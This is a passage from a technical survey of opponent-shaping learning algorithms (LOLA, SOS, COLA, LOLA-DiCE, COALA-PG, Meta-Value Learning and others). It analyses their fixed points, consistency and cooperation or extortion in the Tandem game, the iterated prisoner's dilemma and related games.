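Letcher and colleagues constructed a small game to show the problem. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. Agent 1 pedals with force $x$ and agent 2 with force $y$, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each agent wants to make its own loss as small as possible:

$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y .$$

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and it is zero when $y = -x$. The linear terms give each rider a reason to pedal forwards. Most of what follows depends only on the total $s = x + y$, and the two losses add up to $2s(s-1)$.

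The slope of each agent's loss in its own parameter is $2(s-1)$, so naive learners stop where $s = 1$. They get there from any starting point if the learning rate is below 1/2. Both agents change their parameters by the same amount at each step, so the difference between $x$ and $y$ stays at its initial value and determines which rider ends with the lower loss. The summed loss is 0 at $s = 1$. It would be slightly lower, at −0.5, if $s$ were 1/2, but there each rider could lower its own loss by pedalling harder.

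Every point with $s = 1$ is a stable fixed point. Both agents' own gradients are zero there, and after a small disturbance these gradients do not push the agents further away. Letcher and colleagues prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria as a target for learning, because some Nash equilibria are saddle points that gradient learners should leave.

Now let both agents use LOLA. Agent 1 moves $x$ in the direction

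$$\underbrace{-2(s-1)}_{\text{own gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{4\eta(s-1)}_{\text{response}} \;+\; \underbrace{4\eta s}_{\text{shaping}},$$

and agent 2 moves $y$ by the same expression. At $s = 1$ the own gradient and the response are zero, but the shaping term is $4\eta$, so both agents pedal harder. For $\eta$ below 1/4 they come to rest at

$$x + y = \frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, the total is 1.33 and the summed loss is 0.89 instead of 0. For $\eta$ of 1/4 or more, the agents do not settle. The other versions of LOLA change the size of the error but do not remove it. At $\eta = 0.1$, the total is 1.31 without the Taylor expansion, by a formula Hutter derives, and 1.25 without the response term.

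The same thing can happen in any game where the agents' interests partly differ. At a fixed point, LOLA's own-gradient term is zero, and so is the response term, which contains $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$. The shaping term contains $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$, the direction of change in agent 2's parameters that most increases agent 1's return, which is usually nonzero. But in two-player zero-sum games and games where all agents share one return, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ equals $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ up to sign, so the shaping term vanishes too. Letcher (2018) proves in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in both of these classes.

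Leaving a stable fixed point can benefit both agents. Letcher also gives a game with losses $xy - y$ and $-xy + x$, whose only fixed point is $(0,0)$, where both losses are 0. LOLA agents with $\eta = 0.1$ settle elsewhere, with losses of about −0.12 and −0.07. The Tandem game shows that LOLA does not guarantee such mutual gains.

### Why the behaviour counts as arrogance

Letcher and colleagues call the LOLA agents in the Tandem game "arrogant" because each pedals harder, expecting the other to ease off. At $s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, agent 1 calculates that each unit it adds to $x$ will lower agent 2's next step by 0.2, and that each unit decrease in $y$ will reduce its own loss by 2. Agent 2 makes the same calculation about agent 1. At the resting point, $s = 1.33$, each agent predicts that the other will reduce its force by 0.067, but neither does. The algorithm has no way to correct this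 prediction, even though it fails at every step.

The same assumption helps a LOLA agent when its opponent really is a naive learner. Suppose that agent 1 uses LOLA, agent 2 is naive, and all rates are 0.1. The total force settles at 1.125, but $x$ keeps rising by 0.025 per step and $y$ keeps falling by 0.025. Agent 1's loss falls without limit while agent 2's grows.

Letcher attributes the failure in self-play to two false assumptions, that the opponent is naive and that its next step will already respond to the agent's new parameters. LookAhead avoids the second assumption and preserves every fixed point, but it gives up shaping. Researchers have tried to repair LOLA by limiting the shaping term and by making the opponent model more accurate.

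### Stable Opponent Shaping

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which Letcher and colleagues introduced, adjusts the strength of the shaping term at every step. Let $g$ be the LookAhead directions of both agents written as one long vector, and let $c$ be their shaping terms. The agents move along

$$g + p\,c, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1 .$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives LookAhead, and $p = 1$ gives LOLA. Any constant $p$ above zero would still push the agents off fixed points, so SOS recalculates $p$ at each update as the smaller of two numbers.

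The number $p_1$ keeps the shaping term from overruling LookAhead. If $c$ and $g$ point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their dot product is positive, then $p_1 = 1$. Otherwise

$$p_1 = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{a\,\|g\|^2}{|\,g \cdot c\,|}\right\},$$

where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The shaping term can then cancel at most a fraction $a$ of the movement along $g$.

The number $p_2$ reduces shaping near fixed points. Let $\xi$ be the vector of both agents' naive gradients. If its length is below a second constant $b$, then $p_2 = \|\xi\|^2$, which shrinks to zero at the fixed point. Otherwise $p_2 = 1$.

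When $s = 1.2$ in the Tandem game with $\eta = 0.1$ and $a = b = 0.5$, LookAhead would change each force by −0.32 times the learning rate, and the shaping term would add +0.48 times the learning rate. LOLA's total is therefore +0.16, so LOLA agents move further from the fixed point. SOS sets $p = 1/3$, which cuts the shaping term to +0.16 and makes the total −0.16. At $s = 1.1$, the naive gradients are small enough for $p_2$ to apply, which gives $p = 0.08$, and the agents behave almost exactly like LookAhead agents.

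Letcher and colleagues prove three things about SOS, all for sufficiently small learning rates:

- If it converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
- If it starts close enough to a stable fixed point, it converges there.
- From a random start, it almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction in which naive learners would run away.

The convergence result assumes that the matrix of second derivatives at the fixed point is invertible. That assumption fails in the Tandem game, where the fixed points form a line, so the evidence that SOS reaches them comes from experiments. In 300 runs with a learning rate of 0.1, SOS agents ended with an average loss of 0 and LOLA agents with 4/9 each, as the formula predicts. SOS agents that started at LOLA's resting points moved away from them and improved.

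In the IPD, also over 300 runs, SOS and LOLA both mostly learned tit-for-tat, with average losses close to 1 per round, the level of full cooperation. Naive learning, LookAhead and two other methods designed for convergence mostly ended in defection. Letcher and colleagues set $b$ to only 0.1 in this game because a larger value would switch off shaping over a wider area around every fixed point, including the bad ones.

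The guarantees are local, so they do not determine which fixed point the agents reach. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares alone is also an equilibrium. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, report that LOLA and SOS agents tend towards the hare equilibrium, where each gets a payoff of 1, rather than the stag equilibrium, where each gets 4. Their method adds a learned share of the opponent's loss to each agent's loss and then applies the SOS update.

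SOS is more stable than LOLA, but it also loses some of LOLA's influence. In the Ultimatum game, LOLA had an advantage because the responder learned to refuse unfair offers. Hutter shows that an SOS responder cannot learn this if it calculates $p$ for itself. The responder has only one parameter, LookAhead always pushes that parameter towards accepting, and the rule for $p_1$ prevents SOS from moving it the opposite way.

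The original version of SOS uses one value of $p$ for both agents, which requires coordination that self-interested agents may not have, so Hutter let each agent calculate its own. He then paired SOS with LOLA in the Tandem game, in 100 runs with all rates at 0.1. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. Choosing between the two algorithms is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both do worse than if they had both chosen SOS.

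### Assuming that the opponent also anticipates

SOS leaves LOLA's false model of the opponent in place and limits the damage. A more direct repair is to assume that the opponent uses LOLA too. Foerster and colleagues called this second-order LOLA, and one can continue the sequence to any order. Let $h_1^n$ and $h_2^n$ be the steps that agents of order $n$ would take. Order 0 is the naive step, and each further order takes the previous one as its model of the opponent:

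$$h_1^{n+1} = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\big[ V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + h_2^{n}) \big], \qquad h_2^{n+1} = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2}\big[ V_2(\theta_1 + h_1^{n},\; \theta_2) \big].$$

Order 1 is LOLA. The gradient accounts for how the predicted step depends on the agent's own parameters, so each additional order requires another level of derivatives.

Foerster and colleagues tested second-order LOLA in the IPD to find out whether an agent could exploit LOLA by thinking one level further, which might start an arms race of ever higher orders. Against a naive learner, second-order LOLA earned less than LOLA did (−1.46 a round compared with −1.28) because it models that opponent wrongly. It also earned less against a LOLA agent, as the previous section reported, even though it has the right type of model for that opponent. They found no sign of an arms race in this game, but they did not test two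 second-order agents against each other, so we can conclude little about self-play.

Letcher points out that no agent of finite order can model its opponent correctly in self-play, because an agent of order $n$ assumes that its opponent is of order $n-1$, but the opponent is also of order $n$. He tried second-order LOLA in a game similar to the Tandem game, where naive learners can reach a loss of 0 each. At a rate of 0.05, LOLA agents ended with a loss of about 3 each and second-order agents with about 2.4.

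In the Tandem game itself, the recursion is simple enough to solve. At $\eta = 0.1$ the resting totals for orders 1, 2 and 3 are 1.31, 1.12 and 1.19, and higher orders approach 1.17. At $\eta = 1$, by contrast, there is no limit. *COLA*, the 2022 paper that studied higher orders most closely, proves that each agent's step is then

$$h^n = 2^{\,n+2} - 2(1 + x + y).$$

At a stable fixed point, where $x + y = 1$, a naive learner takes a step of 0, while agents of order 1, 2 and 3 take steps of 4, 12 and 28. At each higher order, an agent expects a larger step from the other and calculates a still larger one for itself. The recursion converges only for $\eta$ below 3/8.

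### Consistent updates

If the recursion does settle, the result has the property that all finite orders lack. Two update rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ are consistent if each is the correct LOLA step against the other:

$$f_1 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\big[ V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)) \big], \qquad f_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2}\big[ V_2(\theta_1 + f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2),\; \theta_2) \big],$$

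for all values of the parameters. Each agent then predicts exactly the step that the other takes. *COLA* proves that the limit of higher-order LOLA is consistent whenever the steps and their derivatives converge.

An earlier method, competitive gradient descent (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019), seemed to give this limit in a single formula. It approximates the game near the current parameters by a simpler one, which includes the interaction between the players' steps and penalises long steps. Both players take the steps that form the Nash equilibrium of this simpler game. The paper stated that expanding the formula as a series "would recover high order LOLA", but *COLA* proved that the series gives higher-order LookAhead instead. Each player chooses the best reply to the other's step without trying to influence it, so the method has no shaping term and ends in mutual defection in the IPD.

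Without such a formula, *COLA* proposes to learn the update rules, a method called Consistent LOLA, or COLA. Two neural networks take the current parameters of both agents as input and output the steps $f_1$ and $f_2$. Training proceeds in three steps:

1. Draw many random pairs of parameters from the region where play will take place.
2. For each pair, measure the difference between the left and right sides of the two consistency equations. This is the consistency loss, and it is zero for a consistent pair of rules.
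3. Adjust the networks by gradient descent to reduce the average loss.

Once the loss stops falling, the networks stay fixed and supply the two agents' updates. The networks are small, with 8 units for the Tandem game and three layers of 16 units for games with probabilities. The method needs only second derivatives, whatever order of reasoning it replaces, but it still requires both agents' parameters and returns.

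### How consistent the learned rules are

The table compares the consistency losses of higher-order LOLA and the learned rules at a low and a high look-ahead rate for each game. Higher-order LOLA is order 6 in the Tandem game and order 4 in the others.

| Game | Look-ahead rate | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.1 | 0.000002 | below $10^{-12}$ |
| Tandem | 1.0 | 131,072 | below $10^{-12}$ |
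| Matching pennies | 1.0 | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.000003 |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum | 0.1 | $6 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.000004 |
| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.0005 |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| IPD | 0.03 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.16 |
| IPD | 1.0 | 381 | 1.06 |

The entry for the Tandem game is huge because its losses are squared differences. By the formula above, each agent's steps at orders 6 and 7 differ by 256 when $\eta = 1$, so the squared differences for the two agents add up to $256^2 + 256^2 = 131{,}072$.

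Each game has a threshold for the look-ahead rate. Below it, updates become more consistent as their order increases, and outside the Tandem game the higher orders are more accurate than the learned rules. Above the threshold, consistency falls as the order increases, and only the learned rules come close to solving the equations. Where both methods work, they find nearly the same update directions. The equations can have more than one solution, but repeated training runs in the Tandem game and matching pennies produced similar rules.

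COLA does less well in the IPD. At a rate of 0.03, its networks have a consistency loss of 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, the rule they were meant to improve. At a rate of 1.0, their loss is much lower than that of higher-order LOLA, but at 1.06 it is still far from zero. COLA's results in the IPD are therefore for agents that are only roughly consistent.

### Does consistency improve play?

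In the IPD, every method learned to defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1.0, higher-order LOLA diverged and earned poor returns, while COLA agents came close to the best possible total with policies that resembled a noisy tit-for-tat. LOLA and SOS also found tit-for-tat at that rate, with less noise, so COLA's consistency brought no visible benefit in the game for which LOLA is best known.

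COLA has its clearest advantage in the Ultimatum game, though only at a high look-ahead rate. At that rate, it was the only method that consistently reached the fair split, while LOLA, SOS, competitive gradient descent and fourth-order LOLA did not.

*COLA* used a single-round version of matching pennies, in which each agent has one parameter, the log-odds of showing heads. At a look-ahead rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA agents converged faster than they did at low rates. Among the rules tested at that rate, the more consistent ones tended to produce less variable losses during training.

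A proof supports the same conclusion for the simple zero-sum game in which naive learners spiral outwards. LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1, whereas the linear consistent rule converges at every rate. At a rate of 2, each LOLA update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 53, while each consistent update reduces it to about 6% of its previous value.

These comparisons use the same number for the look-ahead rate and the agent's own step size, which explains part of LOLA's poor results. In the same zero-sum game, a LOLA agent that keeps $\eta = 2$ but takes steps of size 0.1 reduces the squared distance to 37% of its previous value with each update, so the original steps were too long but their direction was reasonable. In the Tandem game, however, LOLA diverges at high look-ahead rates no matter how small the agents' own steps are. SOS also diverged there at a rate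 of 1.0, which is consistent with its guarantees because they hold only for small rates. COLA and competitive gradient descent both converged.

### Consistent agents still leave stable fixed points

*COLA* proves, using the Tandem game again, that even consistent agents do not always stay at stable fixed points. LOLA's false model of the opponent therefore cannot be the whole reason it fails to preserve these points, though Letcher had suggested it was part of the reason.

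In one pair of consistent rules at $\eta = 1$, both agents take the step $f = \tfrac12(2 - s)$. If agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will take this step, the predicted total is $s + \tfrac12(2-s) = \tfrac12(s+2)$, and agent 1's predicted loss is $\tfrac14(s+2)^2 - 2x$. The slope of this loss in $x$ is $\tfrac12(s-2)$, so agent 1's own step is $\tfrac12(2-s)$, as agent 2 expects. At the stable fixed points, where $s = 1$, both agents increase their force by 1/2. They stop only at $s = 2$, where their losses sum to 4.

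The equations have a second linear solution at this rate, $f = -2(s+1)$, which moves both agents by −4 at the stable fixed points. *COLA* also shows that at any look-ahead rate, a linear consistent solution can preserve at most one of the infinitely many stable fixed points in this game.

Accurate predictions reduce the harm. At $\eta = 0.1$, the limit of higher-order LOLA settles at a total of 1.17, compared with 1.31 for LOLA without the Taylor expansion. The summed loss falls from 0.82 to 0.40, but two naive learners would have had a summed loss of 0. In the experiments, COLA agents also settled away from the stable fixed points. The paper concludes that opponent shaping remains arrogant even with consistent agents and calls this a fundamental open problem.

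The consistency equations still contain the false assumption about timing. Agent 1 differentiates through $f_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if agent 2's current step would adjust to agent 1's new parameters. Each agent correctly predicts the step the other will take from the current parameters, but wrongly expects its own update to change that step.

Letcher had already tried removing this expectation from second-order LOLA, so that the agent predicts a LOLA opponent's step but treats it as a constant when differentiating. In his relative of the Tandem game, two such agents ended with slightly negative losses, which is better than naive learners that share the burden equally. The same calculation for the Tandem game at $\eta = 0.1$ gives a total of 0.95 and a summed loss of −0.09. These agents also leave the stable fixed points, but they do so because each lowers its own parameter, expecting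 the opponent to raise its own. Letcher proves that in a broad class of games, a small enough step of this kind away from a Nash equilibrium lowers both agents' losses.

Like LookAhead, this variant treats the other agent's next step as fixed, so it cannot build the reciprocity that the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) requires.

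## Is it better to look more learning steps ahead?

LOLA predicts one naive learning step, but a real opponent takes many. An agent can instead predict several steps and differentiate through all of them, which is called unrolling. Predicting more steps makes an agent better at exploiting naive learners. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), however, two agents that look many steps ahead cooperate less than two that look one or two steps ahead.

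### Unrolling several steps

Agent 1 starts from the opponent's current parameters, $\theta_2^{(0)} = \theta_2$, and repeats the naive step $K$ times:

$$\theta_2^{(k+1)} = \theta_2^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big(\theta_1, \theta_2^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

Agent 1 then changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2^{(K)})$, where $K$ is the number of look-ahead steps. Setting $K = 1$ gives LOLA without the Taylor expansion. Agent 1's policy stays fixed throughout the prediction.

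To differentiate this objective, agent 1 keeps track of how much its parameters have influenced the predicted ones. Let $D_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\theta_2^{(k)}$ with respect to $\theta_1$, starting at $D_0 = 0$. Then

$$D_{k+1} = (I + \eta H_k)\, D_k + \eta M_k ,$$

where $H_k$ holds the second derivatives of $V_2$ in agent 2's own parameters and $M_k$ holds the mixed ones. The term $\eta M_k$ is the new influence at each step, as in LOLA. The factor $I + \eta H_k$ carries earlier influence forward and can shrink or amplify it. It does the same to any error in the prediction.

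In the Ultimatum game, the proposer's gradient is $5 - 8q$, which does not depend on the proposer's own policy. Ten steps at rate $\eta$ therefore equal one step at rate $10\eta$, and the responder learns to refuse unfair offers once $\eta$ exceeds 1/340 with ten steps, compared with 1/34 with one. In most games, the opponent's gradient changes as its own policy moves. Unrolling recomputes the gradient at each step, whereas one long step continues in the initial direction.

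### DiCE makes repeated differentiation possible

Agents that estimate gradients from play need a way to differentiate those estimates again. Programmers usually obtain a policy gradient by having a deep-learning library automatically differentiate a "surrogate loss", which multiplies the logarithm of each action's probability by the sampled return that followed and treats that return as a fixed number. The first derivative of this loss is a correct estimate of the gradient, but higher derivatives can be missing terms.

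Opponent shaping depends on the missing term. Agent 2's estimated step is an average of sampled returns multiplied by the scores of agent 2's actions. The parameters $\theta_1$ do not appear in that formula, because agent 1's policy only affected which episodes occurred. A library that differentiates the estimate with respect to $\theta_1$ therefore returns zero, and the shaping term disappears. The original LOLA paper avoided this problem by deriving the second derivative by hand for a single step.

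Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, introduced an estimator that a library can differentiate any number of times. It multiplies the reward at time $t$ by

$$\square_t = \exp\big(\tau_t - \bot(\tau_t)\big), \qquad \tau_t = \sum_{l \le t} \big[\log \pi_1(u^1_l \mid s_l) + \log \pi_2(u^2_l \mid s_l)\big].$$

The symbol $\bot$ is the stop-gradient introduced with LookAhead. It does not change values, so the exponent is always zero, $\square_t$ always equals 1, and the estimated return stays the same. The derivative of $\square_t$, however, is $\square_t$ times the sum of the scores of all actions up to time $t$. Because $\square_t$ reappears in its own derivative, each further differentiation also produces the right scores. Differentiating $\sum_t \gamma^t \square_t r^2_t$ once with respect to $\theta_2$ and once with respect to $\theta_1$ gives the product of both agents' scores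 that appears in LOLA's hand-derived formula.

A small example shows how large the error from surrogate losses can be. Suppose a random variable is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and the payoff is $1-\theta$ in the first case and $1+\theta$ in the second. The expected payoff is $1 + \theta - 2\theta^2$, so its second derivative is −4. Applying the surrogate method twice gives −2, because the method has frozen the payoff, which depends on $\theta$.

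LOLA-DiCE uses the estimator to unroll $K$ of the opponent's learning steps. Agent 1 simulates a batch of episodes against the current opponent, computes the opponent's predicted step, and repeats the process against the updated opponent. After $K$ predicted steps, it simulates one last batch to compute its own update. Like LOLA, LOLA-DiCE needs the opponent's parameters and rewards.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues tested LOLA-DiCE in the IPD with several numbers of look-ahead steps. They used episodes of 150 rounds, a look-ahead rate of 1 and five runs for each method. With batches of 64 episodes, LOLA-DiCE agents reached high joint returns, while the original LOLA, which needs batches of about 4,000, did not learn stably. One-step LOLA-DiCE uses 128 episodes per update, including the extra batch for the predicted step. They draw no conclusion about the best number of steps, so the experiment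 is better evidence for the DiCE estimator than for looking further ahead.

The method's success in the IPD did not carry over easily to larger games. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) leaves LOLA-DiCE out of its Coin Game comparison because earlier work had found no significant results for it in that game, even in a simplified version where the agents' interests coincided.

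### More look-ahead steps can lead to defection

Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents with memory-one policies in the IPD, using 1, 2, 3, 10 or 20 look-ahead steps and 64 random seeds. They used exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. Agents with few look-ahead steps learned to cooperate, while agents with many ended up defecting against each other.

The assumed learning rate was 10 for one step and 5 for the other settings. Multiplying the number of steps by the rate gives 10, 10, 15, 50 and 100 units of predicted learning, so the one-step and two-step agents look about equally far ahead.

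Meulemans and colleagues attribute the defection to extortion. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the other player's best reply but gives the larger share of the gain to the player using it. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the IPD in 2012. A naive learner is vulnerable to them because it does whatever raises its own return, even if the other player gains more.

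The simplified IPD from the section on LOLA shows why a longer prediction favours extortion. There, agent 1 cooperates with probability $p_1$ after a cooperation and $q_1$ after a defection, and agent 2 with probability $x$ in every round. Agent 2's gradient does not depend on $x$, so after $K$ steps its predicted probability of cooperating is

$$x_K = x + K\eta\,\big[2(p_1 - q_1) - 1\big],$$

up to a maximum of 1. If $x$ starts at one half, agent 1 does best to set $q_1 = 0$ and to choose the smallest $p_1$ that still brings $x_K$ to 1. The table gives that choice and the returns after the predicted steps, on the scale where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2.

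| Predicted learning, $K\eta$ | Agent 1's best $p_1$ | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 0.525 | −0.525 | −1.95 |

Agent 1's best policy is tit-for-tat when its horizon is short, because it has to reward cooperation fully to get the opponent to cooperate in time. With a longer horizon, it can keep most of the gain, since even a slight incentive eventually produces full cooperation.

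Two extorters do badly together. If both use $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0$, each responds to the other's cooperation by cooperating only three times in four. Starting from mutual cooperation, each player's probability of cooperating falls to about 6% after ten rounds, whereas two players with $p = 1$ would keep cooperating.

### Why a nearby prediction helps

An agent facing an extorter has a selfish reason to cooperate more. In the example, the extorter's degree of reciprocity is 0.75, above the threshold of one half, so the other agent's ordinary gradient points towards cooperation. If both agents start as extorters, their gradients can move both towards cooperation.

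LOLA starts its simulated naive learner from the opponent's current parameters. After one or two steps, the simulated opponent still behaves much like the real one, so agent 1's gradient includes both an incentive to shape the opponent and an incentive to cooperate with the extorter it faces. After many steps, the simulated opponent has moved far from the real one. Meulemans and colleagues argue that only the incentive to shape then remains, and that it produces extortion.

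To test this, they froze the policy learned with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new, randomly initialised naive learner against it. The naive learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms. An unconditional defector could not have caused this, so the agents earned poor returns against each other because each tried to extort the other.

As a remedy, they also tried adding the ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy to the long-horizon gradient. The ordinary gradient's share was 25% for three look-ahead steps, 40% for ten and 60% for twenty. The mixture improved returns when agents looked many steps ahead. Agents that follow the ordinary gradient alone from random starts usually learn to defect, so the improvement must come from combining the two gradients.

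The same combination works in populations. Meulemans and colleagues first trained agents to shape naive learners. These agents became extortionate, but they learned to cooperate when two of them then trained against each other. Groups reached cooperation when they mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but not when every agent was learning-aware. Even universal unconditional defection is unstable in a mixed group, because a defector gains by starting to reward naive learners that cooperate.

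In a follow-up from the same group, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced this effect without any naive learners that update their parameters. They trained agents that receive the whole history of a 100-round game as input and can adapt to their opponent within it. The agents learned to cooperate when half of their games were against each other and half were against random memory-one policies. They defected when they trained only against each other, or when they were told at the start of each game which opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues also showed that a new agent learns to extort a fixed agent that adapts in this way, and that two such extorters become cooperative when they train together.

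### COALA-PG learns from the opponent's whole learning history

Differentiating through 20 predicted steps requires an accurate model of the opponent at each one. Meulemans and colleagues developed an alternative called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment. The agent plays a series of episodes, and the opponent updates its policy after each. The episodes form one long game, and the agent's policy can use everything it has seen so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find behaviour that increases the agent's reward by influencing the opponent's later updates.

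The main difficulty is that practical learners update from batches of games. Suppose the two agents play $B$ games in parallel. One action affects the rest of its own game, and then all $B$ games in later episodes, because the opponent has changed. COALA-PG multiplies the score of an action in game $b$ by

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{\text{rest of episode}} r^{b} \;+\; \sum_{b'=1}^{B} \;\sum_{\text{later episodes}} r^{b'}\Big)$$

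and sums the results over all actions and games. Each action has only about a $1/B$ share in the opponent's update, so its effect on any later game is small. The factor $1/B$ on current rewards and the sum over all games keep immediate and later consequences in proportion. Without that factor on current rewards, the signal for shaping becomes negligible in large batches.

COALA-PG needs no second derivatives and no access to the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule, but the agent has to play through many complete learning histories, with naive opponents that start afresh each time. LOLA-DiCE optimises a closely related objective. If the agent's policy ignores earlier episodes and the naive learners start from the other agents' current parameters, COALA-PG follows the gradient of $V_1$ summed over the opponent's successive updates, whereas LOLA-DiCE counts only the return after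 the last update and assumes that the opponent takes exact gradient steps.

The IPD experiments used 16 parallel games, 20 episodes of ten rounds and five random seeds. COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners first taught them to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end. In a group where three out of four opponents were naive, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other. Agents with the same networks but incorrect batch weights ended up defecting, while LOLA-DiCE agents cooperated. The networks were recurrent, so LOLA's success is not limited to policies with five parameters.

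Meulemans and colleagues also used a small grid game in which two players collect apples. The apples grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can freeze the other for a few steps. COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with either of two alternative estimators, divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents left most of the cleaning to their opponents, but the naive learners still earned more than when they faced agents trained with the alternatives.

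### Meta-MAPG predicts its own learning too

Unrolled LOLA holds agent 1's policy fixed while agent 2 learns, although both will keep learning. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which predicts the updates of both agents. It searches for an initial policy $\theta_1^{(0)}$ that maximises agent 1's summed return over the next $L$ updates, assuming that every agent takes ordinary policy-gradient steps. Its gradient has one term for the current policy, one for that policy's effect on agent 1's later policies and one for its effect on the opponent's later policies.

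A zero-sum game shows why the last term matters. Let $V_1 = uw$ and $V_2 = -uw$, with both learning rates at 0.1 and agent 2 starting at $w = 1$. After one update each, agent 1's return is $(u + 0.1w)(w - 0.1u)$. This is 0.1 at $u = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 2.55 at $u = 4.95$. An agent that treats the opponent's updated $w$ as fixed keeps raising $u$ until it reaches 10, where both the updated $w$ and the return are zero. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with this game, training without the term for the opponent's learning also lowered the agent's return.

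Meta-MAPG played the IPD against new learning opponents, some initially inclined to cooperate and others to defect. It learned to cooperate in the first episodes and to exploit the opponent later. Its total reward over the series of updates was 13.77, compared with 6.13 without the term for the opponent's learning. When the opponents came from a population unlike the one in training, the totals were 11.12 and 7.60. Performance fell when the agents updated from fewer episodes, because noisier updates are harder to predict. It also fell when Meta-MAPG had to estimate the opponent's parameters from the opponent's actions.

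These experiments measure adaptation to a naive learner, so they provide little evidence about how two Meta-MAPG agents would learn together. Each agent would mispredict the other's learning, as two LOLA agents do.

The number of updates is also limited. Lu and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG scales to seven updates in the IPD but not to the 100 they wanted to test, so they built a version with exact gradients that handled 100. Two copies of it scored −1.17 a round against each other, slightly worse than two LOLA agents in the same comparison (−1.09).

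### Meta-Value Learning discounts future policies

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, avoid choosing a fixed number of steps. They assign each pair of policies a meta-value, which counts the return from the current pair and the discounted returns from all the pairs that learning will produce later:

$$W_i(\theta_1, \theta_2) = V_i(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \beta\, W_i(\theta_1', \theta_2'), \qquad \theta_j' = \theta_j + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_j} W_j(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

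The meta-discount $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to distant updates. When both agents use the method, each correctly predicts that the other also follows the gradient of its own meta-value, so the predictions are consistent in the sense of COLA but cover the whole future.

A neural network learns to estimate $W$ by repeatedly comparing its estimate for one pair of policies with the immediate return plus the discounted estimate for the next pair. The agents follow the gradient of the network's output, so they don't need to differentiate through a long series of updates. But the network needs both agents' parameters as input, and the experiments used policies with only one or five parameters.

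Looking further ahead clearly helped in the Logistic Game, where each player controls one number. The game has two stable fixed points. Both players prefer the same one, but neither can reach it alone. Naive learners went to whichever point was nearer. LOLA reached the better point from slightly more starting positions, and raising its look-ahead rate helped little. With $\beta$ above 0.9, Meta-Value Learning reached the better point from every starting position tested.

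In the IPD, with the usual payoffs and a game discount of 0.96, the comparison with LOLA was as follows:

| Agent 1 | Return against a naive learner | Naive learner's return | Return against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.36 | −1.38 | −1.04 |
| Meta-Value Learning | −0.55 | −2.00 | −1.05 |

Against a naive learner, Meta-Value Learning comes close to the extortion limit in the simplified model, where the extorter earns −0.5 and its opponent −2. Yet two Meta-Value agents cooperate, unlike two LOLA agents that look 20 steps ahead. This is probably because neither agent models the other as a naive learner, and because the meta-value includes the return against the opponent's current policy. Including that return resembles the remedy that Meulemans and colleagues used, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

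The method does not beat every opponent. In the IPD, it earned −1.15 against LOLA, which earned −1.03. Cooijmans and colleagues also acknowledge that, like LOLA, it does not preserve the Nash equilibria of the original game.

### Best Response Shaping lets the opponent learn to the end

The furthest agent 1 can look ahead is to an opponent that has finished learning and plays its best reply to agent 1's policy. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) approximates this reply with a neural network called the detective. The detective trains against many versions of agent 1 and learns to maximise its own return against each. It gets information about the current version by simulating how that version would respond to different actions. Agent 1 then differentiates through the detective's choices to estimate how changing its own policy would change the best reply. This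 avoids unrolling the opponent's learning process, but the detective has to reply well to policies it has not met before.

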